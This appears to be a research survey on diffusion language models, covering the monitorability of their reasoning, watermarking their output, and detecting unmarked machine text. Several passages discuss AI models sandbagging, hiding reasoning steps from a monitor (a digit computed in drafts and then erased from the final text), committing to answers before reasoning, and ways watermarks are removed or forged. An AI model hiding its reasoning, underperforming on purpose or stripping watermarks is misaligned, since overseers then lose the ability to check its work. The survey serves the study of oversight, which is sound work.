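| Process GPQA Physics | The problem requires known physics theorems | Yes |
| AIME | Competition mathematics questions come with a hint | No |
| Memory Advice | Stored memories reveal the user's demographic group | No |
| Scruples, first person | The user tells the anecdote as their own | No |
| Scruples, suggest right | The user says the author is not in the wrong | No |
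| WMDP Sandbagging | The prompt threatens deletion if the model shows dangerous knowledge | No |
| Flaky Tools | The model has to interpret a chart that is missing | No |

The score for each task runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no cases, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. Engels and colleagues found the two models similarly monitorable on the six tasks.

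DiffusionGemma achieved this even though its reasoning was shorter than Gemma 4's on every task. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the difference in length should, if anything, have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. The audit could not correct for this difference because developers cannot set the length of either model's reasoning.

The six missing tasks weaken the result more. In five of them, at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt, which left the monitor with too little to detect. In Flaky Tools, DiffusionGemma never pretended to have read the missing chart, so there was no lie for a monitor to catch. The result therefore covers neither of the tasks closest to deliberate deception, which were Flaky Tools and WMDP Sandbagging, where a model might give wrong answers on purpose. The remaining tasks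 cover only hints, one kind of social pressure and the use of theorems.

The tests also provide little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas. On seven capability benchmarks, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an average output of 4,001 tokens when the model writes out its reasoning, which fills about 16 canvases. DiffusionGemma proceeds autoregressively from one canvas to the next, and Engels and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the similar scores. They did not test tasks that the model could reason through in under 256 tokens, and they acknowledge that monitorability could be much lower on such tasks.

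### Reasoning out of order

Within a canvas, the model may settle on tokens in a different order from the one in which they appear in the finished text. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) provides the fullest measurements of this. It reports when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token in 600 answers, five for each of 120 prompts. It summarises the order with a correlation that is 1 if the sampler always accepts tokens from left to right and 0 if position makes no difference.

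| Type of task | Correlation between position and order of acceptance |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 |
| Completing code | 0.43 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 |
| Factual questions | 0.46 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 |
| JSON, a format for structured data | −0.04 |

DiffusionGemma thus leans towards left-to-right order in everything except JSON, whose brackets and labels are predictable from the start. For mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.59 when Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens in fours to 0.91 when they grouped them in blocks of 64. The beginning of a solution usually settles before the end, but the order within each sentence is much less regular. Part of that order is unknown, because the sampler accepted about 25 mathematics tokens at once and tokens accepted together have no order.

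The sampler can also withdraw a token after accepting it, and it did so at least once in 380 of the 600 answers. This happened 7.5 times per answer on average, but the median was 2, so a minority of answers account for most of the withdrawals.

Engels and colleagues looked at individual answers to see what this freedom allows. They asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it was almost certain that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, the filler that follows the end of an answer, although most of the words were still undecided. The finished answer had 50 tokens. They turned such predictions into an estimate of the answer's length,

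expected length = (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + … + (1 − q₂₅₆)

where q is the probability that a position will hold padding. As they varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate followed the final length closely after the first step and almost perfectly after the third.

In another case, the later part of an answer corrected the beginning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after. The model initially favoured 9, which is correct only if 400 is included. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8. But sometimes an early answer and the words around it become fixed before the reasoning has settled, especially if a change would shift all the later text by a token.

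When it writes code, the model often starts with the function's name and outline, moves on to the main loop, and only then fills in the variables and comments that come earlier in the function. The finished text is still readable, but an overseer who reads it from top to bottom may be wrong about which parts led to which. The drafts can correct that mistake because they show the order in which the predictions appeared. An overseer doesn't need drafts to recover this order for an autoregressive model, which generates text in the order it is read.

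### Alternatives and working that disappear

Sometimes the predictions at an intermediate step don't form a single coherent text. In the simplest case, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing, a word is sure to appear but its position is not yet fixed. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the description before the word's final positions were fixed. Smearing did not occur when each item depended on the one before it, as in a number sequence that must be computed term by term.

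Whole sequences can also overlap. In the square-number problem, step 3 was a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the text, one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and one with a single-digit answer. The rest of the sentence came one position later in the first version than in the second. By the next step, only the single-digit version was left. A monitor that lists the likely tokens at each position will show fragments of both versions, and it may be hard to tell which fragments belong together.

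In this example, the overlap mainly concerned spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model might also hold two texts with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing case. The follow-up appears to have found one. Asked for a sentence that reads the same when its words are reversed, DiffusionGemma first drafted a line about falling leaves, then switched to "All for one and one for all." The second sentence had gradually gained probability while the first was still in the draft. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing the second sentence's probability from the vectors, so the vectors influenced the model's choice of sentence.

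They also tested whether the model computes with options other than the most probable one. They asked it to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally replied "G, J". Partway through, they added some probability for H at the first position, while keeping G the most probable. One step later, the answer had changed from J to K. When they added several letters at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict. The effect disappeared when the task used multiplication instead of a fixed shift.

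So DiffusionGemma can use information that its most likely tokens do not show. But in each of these cases, the information was a mixture of ordinary tokens, and anyone with access to the probabilities could read it. The follow-up found no example of the vectors carrying out a complex computation that people could not interpret.

In the case most relevant to monitoring, DiffusionGemma erased a digit it had needed to reach its answer, so the finished text doesn't show it. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, but with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model needs the true number to calculate the next term but must not show it. DiffusionGemma sometimes did this by writing the 3, using it to work out later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms were stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive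 model, could not do the task without writing out its reasoning.

In this example, a reader can work out the missing digit from the instructions. In a less artificial task, the discarded step might be a motive or an assumption that appears only in the drafts. Engels and colleagues present single examples and list their frequency among the open questions, so we don't know how often a model discards steps this way.

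These examples also show why the claim about algorithmic transparency in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* is too strong. The evidence that the vectors translate into tokens concerns variable transparency. Engels and colleagues think algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. The report also cites Asaria and colleagues for the claim, but they measured the order in which tokens were accepted and did not examine the vectors.

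### Answers that settle before their reasoning

If a model settles on an answer first and writes the reasoning afterwards, an overseer may learn little from the reasoning about where the answer came from. Autoregressive models do this too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls the result a pre-committed answer and looks for signs of it in the model's internal states before the reasoning begins. A diffusion model has more opportunity to commit early, because the answer has a place in the text from the first step and the model predicts what goes there at every step.

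*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model. For school mathematics problems that LLaDA ended up solving, the paper measured how early the correct answer first became the model's leading prediction.

| How LLaDA filled in its 256 tokens | Correct answer by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
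|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, in blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added as a cue | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, in a single block | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The reasoning tokens changed often before they settled, while the answer tokens changed less and settled earlier. When LLaDA filled in tokens in a random order, it had usually found the answer within the first quarter of the steps. Much of the reasoning in the finished text can't have contributed to that first correct prediction.

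The difference between the sampling orders is harder to interpret, because the block length also changed and could be responsible. The figures also leave out problems that LLaDA got wrong. If it solved fewer problems in random order, the remaining ones would tend to be easy, and a model can often answer easy problems without much reasoning. The effect of the cue is clearer. It shows the model where the answer will go, and adding it makes an early prediction much more likely when the sampling order stays the same.

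*Time Is a Feature* (2025) finds that diffusion models often reach the correct answer at an intermediate step and later overwrite it with a wrong one, so an early correct prediction does not show that the model has settled on that answer. In one example, a model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 and then lost it. Li and colleagues counted only answers that were correct at the end, so their figures exclude these cases. An overseer would want to know about a discarded correct answer because it could be a sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, though it could also be an ordinary mistake.

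In DiffusionGemma, whether the answer settles before or after the reasoning seems to depend on the problem's difficulty. The follow-up researchers gave the model trick questions, counting problems, hard arithmetic and problems with several linked steps. They replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, held those tokens in place throughout, and checked whether the answer changed. It seldom changed on easy problems, where the answer had usually settled before the reasoning. It changed more often on hard problems, where the answer tended to settle after the reasoning.

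This pattern is fairly reassuring, because the model appears to use its reasoning on hard tasks, where monitors need it most. It also resembles the finding METR describes for autoregressive models. But the set of problems was small, and the follow-up gives no matching results for Gemma 4, so it can't show whether the conversion to diffusion made after-the-fact reasoning more common.

Diffusion may even make pre-committed answers easier to detect. Researchers have to interfere with an autoregressive model's reasoning or interpret its internal states to find such an answer, whereas they can watch the answer's position in a diffusion model's drafts. Engels and colleagues suggest that if the answer appears in one step and the model then spends many steps on a convincing explanation, the answer probably came from a shallow rule of thumb. A monitor with access to the drafts could flag such cases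 automatically, though nobody has tested whether drafts improve a monitor's score.

### Monitoring without reading the text

Some monitors use probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in the model's internal states rather than its text. A developer who converts an autoregressive model to diffusion would like to keep using the probes built for the original. The follow-up researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, and applied them to DiffusionGemma without retraining. The probes kept most of their accuracy, even though the two models' internal states differed noticeably in the later layers.

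The researchers also found directions in Gemma 4's internal states that correspond to concepts such as happiness. When they pushed DiffusionGemma along these directions, its text usually changed in the expected way. Both results suggest that converting a model need not disable safeguards based on its internal states. Neither shows how well a probe for deception would transfer, and deception may be harder to recognise than clickbait.

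The classifiers that Hazimeh and colleagues trained on LLaDA's internal states were also probes. *D^2-Monitor* (2026) applies linear probes to the states from all denoising steps to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and notes that the probes take little enough compute to run all the time. Another possible signal is the model's confidence. Asaria and colleagues divided DiffusionGemma's mathematics answers into thirds by entropy at the moment of acceptance. The most confident third were all correct, compared with 67% and 62% of the answers in the other two groups. On factual questions, confidence did not predict correctness, so a monitor that treated confident answers as correct would be unreliable there.

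### How far the findings extend

Engels and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which built the model. That may give them an interest in a favourable result, but they published unfavourable examples as well as reassuring ones. Outsiders can check the work because the weights are open, and the follow-up checked the part about the vectors. The comparison of monitorability scores, which matters most for the claim of no added risk, has not been checked in the same way.

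A larger uncertainty is that DiffusionGemma's parameters came from a model that had already learned to reason in ordinary left-to-right English, which may be why its drafts are readable. A diffusion model trained from scratch might reason differently. LLaDA and Dream offer a rough comparison, because LLaDA was trained from scratch and Dream was adapted from Qwen 2.5, an autoregressive model. According to *MDPO* (2025), Qwen was originally trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the diffusion training that followed used 580 billion, about 3% as many.

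Studies of the two models disagree about the effect of that ancestry. On mathematics problems, *MDPO* finds that Dream is more confident about tokens near the start, like an autoregressive model, while LLaDA is confident about tokens near both ends. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) finds nearly the opposite, with LLaDA filling in text almost from left to right and Dream working more flexibly. The disagreement may come from the sampling settings, which matter more than the training data according to *Lost in Diffusion*, and from the difference between measuring confidence and measuring the order in which tokens are kept. Either way, a model's ancestry alone doesn't predict how orderly its reasoning will be, and neither study measured whether that reasoning can be monitored.

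Training could also make DiffusionGemma's reasoning harder to monitor, even if its design stayed the same. Its vectors stay close to token embeddings partly because of how the model computes them, but Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could make a model's intermediate states more opaque. Larger canvases would let more of the reasoning happen before any text becomes fixed. Engels and colleagues also studied a model with no known incentive to conceal anything. They recommend trying to train DiffusionGemma to reason in its drafts and hide this from the final text, but no one has reported doing so.

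The audit also did not test a monitor in everyday use. A service that read only the finished text to save money would miss cases like the vanished 3, and it would have no warning if a later version of the model did more of its reasoning in the drafts.

For flow-based models over continuous vectors, the closest evidence comes from latent reasoning models, which are autoregressive but replace some of their written reasoning with a small number of vectors. These vectors need not be mixtures of tokens, so the cuts that worked on DiffusionGemma may not apply. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered some intermediate calculations from such vectors, and another experiment in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model whose output looked normal. Monitoring may therefore remain possible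 without readable drafts, but it would depend on tools that interpret the vectors, and an overseer could no longer check those tools by reading the reasoning.

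## Experiments on watermarking text from diffusion models

A watermark detector needs only the finished text and the key, whereas a monitor may need a diffusion model's drafts or internal states. The generation method still matters when the provider inserts the watermark, because the usual technique assumes the model writes from left to right. Experiments since September 2025 have measured how much of the usual watermark is lost in text from diffusion models and how much a redesigned watermark can recover.

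### An autoregressive watermark, applied unchanged

The simplest way to adapt the red-green watermark is to mark a token only if its context is already in place. Gloaguen and colleagues detected 63% of LLaDA's texts this way, as mentioned earlier, and 49% of Dream's, both with one preceding token as context and a 1% false positive rate. The texts were answers to 600 prompts and averaged 275 tokens for LLaDA and 213 for Dream. Wu and colleagues used a weaker watermark and texts of 200 tokens. Depending on the model and the type of text, they detected 50% to 71% at a 1% false positive rate and 30% to 54% at 0.5%. A university that screens 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them at the 1% rate and 50 at 0.5%.

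To see how much the order mattered, Gloaguen and colleagues made LLaDA fill in its tokens from left to right. The unmodified watermark became much easier to detect and performed almost as well as their redesigned version. With this order, the unmodified watermark is the same one that autoregressive models use, so the result is close to a like-for-like comparison. A real autoregressive model might still have more or fewer plausible words to choose from at each position than LLaDA does, which also affects detection.

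Another family of watermarks leaves the probabilities of words unchanged and uses the key and the preceding words to generate the random numbers that select each word. These watermarks also work less well when the preceding words are missing. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted one to LLaDA in the same simple way, and its detection rate was about 30 percentage points lower than that of their own watermark at a weak setting.

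### Marking in expectation

Gloaguen and colleagues' redesign uses the fact that a diffusion model predicts every position at every step. Even if the preceding token isn't fixed, the model has probabilities for what it will be. The watermark can therefore favour tokens that will probably turn out green. It can also favour tokens that will probably make the next token green. The new probability of a token v is

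new p(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(δ · A(v)) · exp(δ · B(v))

Here A(v) is the chance that v will be green, given the current predictions for the preceding token, and B(v) is the chance that the following token will be green if the model chooses v. As before, δ sets the strength of the watermark. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the model is filling three blanks in "It was □ □ □". It gives "quite" 70% and "rather" 30% in the first, "cold" and "grey" 50% each in the second, and "outside" 80% and "today" 20% in the third. The key makes "cold" green after "quite" and "grey" green after "rather". It also makes "outside" green after "cold" and "today" green after "grey". With δ = 2, the calculation for the middle word is:

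| | "cold" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 50% | 50% |
| A, chance of being green | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B, chance of making the next word green | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier, exp(2 · (A + B)) | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| New probability | 88% | 12% |

If the predictions for the other two blanks stay the same, the chance of being green rises from 50% to 65% for the middle word and from 50% to 73% for the last word. The unmodified watermark would leave the middle word at 50%, because "quite" was not yet in place. Once the preceding word is certain, A is either 1 or 0 and its multiplier becomes the ordinary red-green bonus. The detector doesn't need to change, so a platform that already checks for a provider's red-green watermark could use the same software on diffusion text.

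The redesigned watermark raised detection to 99% for both LLaDA and Dream, at the same 1% false positive rate. With LLaDA, it needed only about 50 tokens to match what the unmodified watermark achieved with 350. It also grew stronger when LLaDA used fewer denoising steps, which is useful because providers have a commercial reason to use few. When Gloaguen and colleagues had a version of Dream fill gaps in news-style articles, detection was again 99% at the recommended settings.

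The watermark's effect on quality is harder to dismiss than the paper's phrase "minimal quality impact" suggests. The perplexity of LLaDA's text, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from about 4.8 to 6.7, roughly the same increase as with the unmodified watermark. LLaDA's average accuracy across six benchmarks fell from 59.4% to 56.0%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 55.1%. Dream's average hardly changed. The benchmarks used a low temperature, which concentrates the probabilities on a few words, so a watermark has to distort them more to be detectable. Without a matching test on an autoregressive model, we can't say whether watermarking harms quality more in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones.

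Gloaguen and colleagues describe the extra computation for their watermark as small. However, in *LR-DWM*, Raban, Fetaya and Chechik (2026) timed several watermarks on an NVIDIA H100 chip and found that Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark slowed generation more than their own did. Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark also needs some randomness in sampling, because it can't change a choice the model is already certain to make.

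### Using the neighbours on both sides

When the preceding token is missing, Wu and colleagues' DMark builds the green list from the model's most likely prediction of that token. If the prediction turns out wrong, the chosen token is green only by chance. DMark also uses the following token if that is already in place. In the example above, if the draft reads "It was □ □ outside", the watermark can favour "cold" for the second blank because "cold" makes "outside" green. The full version uses both neighbours and predicts any that are missing.

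Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on texts of 200 tokens, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Version | LLaDA, web text | LLaDA, answers | Dream, web text | Dream, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified watermark | 49.6% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Guessed preceding token | 54.2% | 76.0% | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Both neighbours, no guessing | 74.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Both neighbours, with guessing | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.5% |

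Looking in both directions helps more than guessing blank neighbours because it uses real tokens. Without guessing, though, it doesn't watermark any token whose neighbours are both blank when the model chooses it.

DMark adds its bonus to the model's scores before the sampler picks a token, so it also works when the sampler always takes the top-scoring one. In the four examples Wu and colleagues print, perplexity is between 2.3 and 3.8 without the watermark and between 3.4 and 6.0 with it. A stronger setting, δ = 5, raised detection to 100% but also raised the perplexity of LLaDA's answers from 6.3 to 15.2.

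DMark needs extra memory because it stores a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, which it uses to find quickly which tokens would make the following one green. Raban and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the graphics chip's peak memory use. For DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the table would have about 69 billion entries and take up 8.6 gigabytes at one bit each. A data centre could spare that much memory more easily than a home computer could.

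Raban and colleagues' own watermark, LR-DWM, avoids the table by using two keys. One key turns the left neighbour into a green list, and the other does the same with the right neighbour. Each list covers half the vocabulary, and a token gets a bonus for each list it is on. The detector then scores each token:

s = (1 if it is on the left neighbour's list) + (1 if it is on the right neighbour's list) − 1

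In unmarked text, the token scores average zero, with a variance of 1/2. The detector divides their sum by its standard deviation, √(T/2) for T tokens, or about 12.2 for 300 tokens. The result averaged 6.65 for marked texts from LLaDA, at a setting that detected all of them with 1% false positives.

This works in any order because whichever of two neighbouring tokens is generated second can be matched to the one already there. But the detector checks each pair twice, and only one check carries the watermark, so the other adds noise. In theory, LR-DWM's test score should therefore be lower than DMark's by a factor of √2 for the same strength of marking. The loss hardly shows in practice. With both methods set to detect 99% of LLaDA's texts, perplexity was 3.32 for LR-DWM and 3.28 for DMark, a difference well within the margin of error. LR-DWM took about as much time and memory as the model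 without a watermark.

### Marking by position, by order and by block

A watermark can also work without using neighbouring tokens. In *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, the key and a token's position in the text determine a random number r between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The sampler picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. Between two equally likely words, it picks the one with the higher r. Across many keys, each word still comes up with probability p. The detector regenerates the numbers and checks whether those for the words in the text are unusually high.

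On LLaDA, this method detected 96.0% of texts, with 2.3% false positives. The paper proves that the method preserves the model's probabilities at each step, yet the average quality score from GPT-4 fell from 8.3 to 7.6 out of 10. A carefully tuned green-list watermark detected 94.0%, with 2.8% false positives, and scored 8.0, but achieving that higher quality required testing many combinations of settings. Marking by position is also vulnerable to editing, because one inserted word shifts every later word to a new position. The detector tries several starting points, which helps if someone cuts the opening but less if someone adds words in the middle.

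Developers can also watermark a diffusion model's text through the order in which the model fills its blanks, an option that autoregressive models lack. *TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) describes a scheme called dgMARK that leaves the word probabilities unchanged but favors filling positions where the predicted token's number in the vocabulary and its position in the text are both odd or both even. In the paper's tests on LLaDA, dgMARK's watermark was detected in 83% of news summaries at a 1% false positive rate.

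The paper's own scheme, TIDEmark, marks several tokens jointly. Suppose the model is choosing "cold" or "grey" for one position and "outside" or "today" for the next, and each word has a 50% probability. The key allows only "cold outside" and "grey today" in some blocks of text, and only "cold today" and "grey outside" in others. Each word still appears half the time, but someone with the key can check whether the pairs are the ones it allows. TIDEmark applies this idea to blocks of 32 tokens with many options per position, and favours high-scoring combinations instead of forbidding the rest.

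The basic version waits until the model has finished a block, then chooses each word again using the probabilities the model gave when it last wrote that word. Luxembourg and colleagues prove that this preserves the average probability of every word, but acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to whole texts. For example, the model may have been undecided between "San" and "New" when it wrote "San", and almost certain of "Diego" afterwards, so choosing again could produce "New Diego".

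The basic version detected 51.5% of LLaDA's news summaries of up to 512 tokens at a 1% false positive rate. A stronger setting, which gives up the guarantee, detected 83.0%. A measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 26.9 to 26.3. Generating text took 8.5% longer than without a watermark, or 26.8% longer in a version that marks tokens during denoising. The detection rates are uncertain because Luxembourg and colleagues used only about 200 unmarked texts, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to about two texts, and because they set and checked the threshold on the same texts.

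They also tested LLaDA 2.1, which can revise tokens it has already written. Using a simple green list determined by position, they detected 96% of its watermarked summaries at a 1% false positive rate, with little loss of quality. So revision doesn't prevent watermarking, which is encouraging for DiffusionGemma.

Code is harder to watermark, because changing a word can break the program. LLaDA 2.1 solved 84.2% of the HumanEval problems without a watermark. With basic TIDEmark, it solved 79.3%, but the detector found the watermark in only 4.3% of the programs. TIDEmark's stronger setting raised detection to 67.7% but cut the share of problems solved to 34.8%. The same trade-off applies to autoregressive models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact.

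All of these experiments used models from the LLaDA and Dream families, and *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the research as only just beginning. It would be risky to assume that the results carry over to flow-based models. In the continuous model of Lee and colleagues, the only random choice is the initial noise, so a watermark that changes how the sampler draws each token could not be applied. Watermarks for image generators may be a better starting point, since some of them hide a pattern in the initial noise. Gloaguen and colleagues rule out image methods for discrete models because those methods need continuous values, but flow-based models over continuous vectors have such values. The detector would still need a way to recover the pattern from the finished words.

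### What survives editing

Most of the redesigned watermarks survive light editing but not heavy rewriting. Gloaguen and colleagues could still reliably detect the watermark in LLaDA texts of about 300 tokens after deleting or replacing up to 30% of the words. Paraphrasing with GPT-5 mini and translating into Chinese and back reduced detection more, although using longer texts restored some of it.

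Wu and colleagues measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. DMark detected 88% of texts after they deleted a fifth of the tokens and 84% after they replaced a fifth. Detection fell to 73% after a light paraphrase by a specialised program and to 51% after a paraphrase by GPT-5 nano. With the unmodified watermark, it fell to 30% and 17% after the same two paraphrases, so the redesign helps against paraphrasing as well. LR-DWM detected 97% of texts after a fifth of the words were deleted, but only 56% after translation into Chinese and back and 16% after a paraphrase by a small Qwen model.

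Luxembourg and colleagues applied the same edits to text watermarked with several schemes. The table shows the share of LLaDA's answers to financial questions that each scheme detected, at a threshold that flagged 5% of unedited, unwatermarked texts. Both versions of TIDEmark use its strongest setting.

| Scheme | A fifth of words deleted | A fifth of words replaced | Translated into German and back | Rewritten by a small model |
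|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DWM | 21.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| DMark | 91.5% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 15.5% |
| dgMARK | 21.0% | 33.0% | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| TIDEmark, marked by block number | 74.5% | 95.5% | 62.0% | 20.5% |
| TIDEmark, marked by preceding text | 63.0% | 58.5% | 35.5% | 10.5% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would score 5%, so little of any watermark survived the rewriting. The version of TIDEmark that uses block numbers holds up best when words are replaced, but the detector may be unable to identify which blocks an excerpt came from.

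The low scores for LR-DWM contradict Raban and colleagues' own results, probably because the comparison used a weaker setting. In the comparison, LR-DWM barely changed how predictable the unedited text was, while DMark made it noticeably less predictable. To rank the watermarks fairly, researchers would first need to adjust them to have the same effect on quality.

Paraphrasing also defeats watermarks on autoregressive text, so this weakness is not new. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark but that replacing every word will. Someone who wants to hide a text's origin can ask another model to rewrite it, whichever kind of model wrote the original.

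Watermarks can also be forged deliberately. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker almost exactly reconstructed a green list that stayed the same for every token. The attacker could then remove the watermark or add it to text that the model didn't generate. Lists that depend on neighbouring tokens are harder to copy, particularly when they depend on more of them. Some of the simplest ways to make a watermark independent of the order in which tokens are generated, such as using a fixed list, are therefore also the least secure.

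### Models that anyone can download

Like the sampling defences against harmful requests, these watermarks are not part of the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads LLaDA, Dream or DiffusionGemma can leave them out. The same is true of Gemma 4 and other open-weight autoregressive models, so this loophole does not make diffusion models riskier than autoregressive ones.

Building the watermark into the model's parameters would make it harder to leave out. GaussMark does this by adding a small amount of secret random noise to some of the parameters, and its detector checks whether a text fits that noise unusually well. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted GaussMark to LLaDA and found that its watermark was harder to detect than their own for the same loss of quality. Detection also takes a lot of computation, because it requires running the model on each text and then backpropagating through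 part of it. The method doesn't help with models whose unmarked parameters are already public.

Watermarking is more promising for closed models because their developers control the servers that run them. Inception could watermark all the text that Mercury sends to users, and Google could do the same for Gemini Diffusion.

### Who marks text, and who has to

Large providers have begun to watermark text, partly because of European law. Anthropic says that the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. In July, Anthropic signed a Code of Practice for marking such content, which has about 190 signatories. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits Anthropic to machine-readable marking from launch for models it releases in the EU on or after 2 August. Models launched earlier have a transition period, and Anthropic is adding watermarks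 to its earlier models over the coming months.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. It uses a key and a few preceding words to choose between equally suitable words. The method therefore depends on left-to-right order, as the red-green watermark does, and would lose some of its signal if a provider moved it unchanged to a diffusion model. One way to adapt it would be to seed the random numbers by position, as *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* does.

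The legal duty to mark output seems to depend on what a system produces, not how it produces it. The United Nations University describes the duty as covering text, images, audio and video, which would include text from a model that writes in any order. The generation method could still matter because, according to the Free Press Journal, providers must mark their output only where this is technically feasible. Before September 2025, the provider of a diffusion model could have argued that no reliable watermark existed for it. That argument is now much weaker for ordinary prose, since published experiments report detection rates of 99%, but it may still have some force for code and very short texts. Both sources summarize the law, and a dispute would be decided on the wording of the AI Act and the Code.

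None of these statements shows that a provider marks the output of a diffusion model. Anthropic's statements concern Claude, which writes one word at a time. Google has watermarking technology, but its model card for DiffusionGemma does not mention watermarks. Inception released Mercury 3 more than two months after the duty took effect. If the company offers the model in the EU, a transition period for models launched before August would not cover it.

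## Experiments on detecting unmarked text

Machine-written text may carry no watermark, so teachers, publishers and platforms also use detectors that look for signs of machine writing in the text alone. Most of these detectors were developed for autoregressive models, and a 2025 study concludes that they often miss text from a diffusion model. But the study reports no results from real detectors, and its measurements support the conclusion for only one of its two writing tasks.

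### Perplexity, burstiness and trained classifiers

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model that serves as the scorer. The scorer reads from left to right and gives each of the N tokens a probability p based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means the scorer's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Language models tend to pick likely words, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

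Suppose the scorer gives the four words of "San Diego is sunny" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The perplexity is 3.4. If the last word is "hazy" instead, with a probability of 0.005, the perplexity rises to 8.6.

Burstiness is how much the surprise varies within a text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, compares the perplexity of different sentences, on the assumption that people mix plain and surprising sentences more than models do. DetectGPT, a research method, rewords the text slightly many times and compares the scores:

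D = log p(text) − average of log p(reworded text)

Almost any change to a model's own output tends to make the text less probable under that model, so a high D suggests that a machine wrote it.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors, describes Pangram and Originality.ai this way and notes that Pangram doesn't use perplexity. A trained classifier can pick up any regularity in its training examples, but it may fail on text unlike those examples.

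### Why the order of writing might matter

An autoregressive model chooses each word based on its probability given the words before it, which is also what the scorer measures. A diffusion model may choose "hazy" because it has already drafted a later sentence about smoke. The scorer uses only the words before "hazy", so it gives the word a low probability.

This effect can cancel out over a whole text. The scorer assigns the smoke a higher probability after "hazy" than after "sunny". Perplexity depends only on the text's total probability, which is the same whatever order the writer chose the words in. A gap in average perplexity must therefore come from differences in what the models learned or how they sample.

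Sampling settings could easily produce a difference in perplexity. At a temperature of zero, an autoregressive model always picks the most probable next token, which lowers perplexity. A diffusion model at the same setting picks the most probable token given the draft on both sides, and we can't tell from theory alone whether the result will have higher or lower perplexity under a left-to-right scorer.

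### LLaDA, LLaMA and human abstracts

Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, compared the diffusion model LLaDA 8B with Meta's autoregressive LLaMA 7B. For each of 500 research papers, both models rephrased the abstract and wrote a new one from the title alone. This produced 2,000 texts of up to 128 tokens, all at a temperature of zero. LLaDA used 128 steps, or one token per step.

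Tarım and Onan measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older autoregressive model. They measured burstiness as the variation in sentence length, although elsewhere in the paper they define it as the variation in sentence perplexity, which is closer to what GPTZero uses. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table gives the averages.

| Task and measure | Human | LLaMA | LLaDA |
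|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: perplexity | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Rephrasing: burstiness | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Rephrasing: lexical diversity | 0.770 | 0.745 | 0.834 |
| Writing from a title: perplexity | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| Writing from a title: burstiness | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.184 |
| Writing from a title: lexical diversity | 0.770 | 0.883 | 0.755 |

They also measured grammatical errors, the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and overlap with the original abstract.

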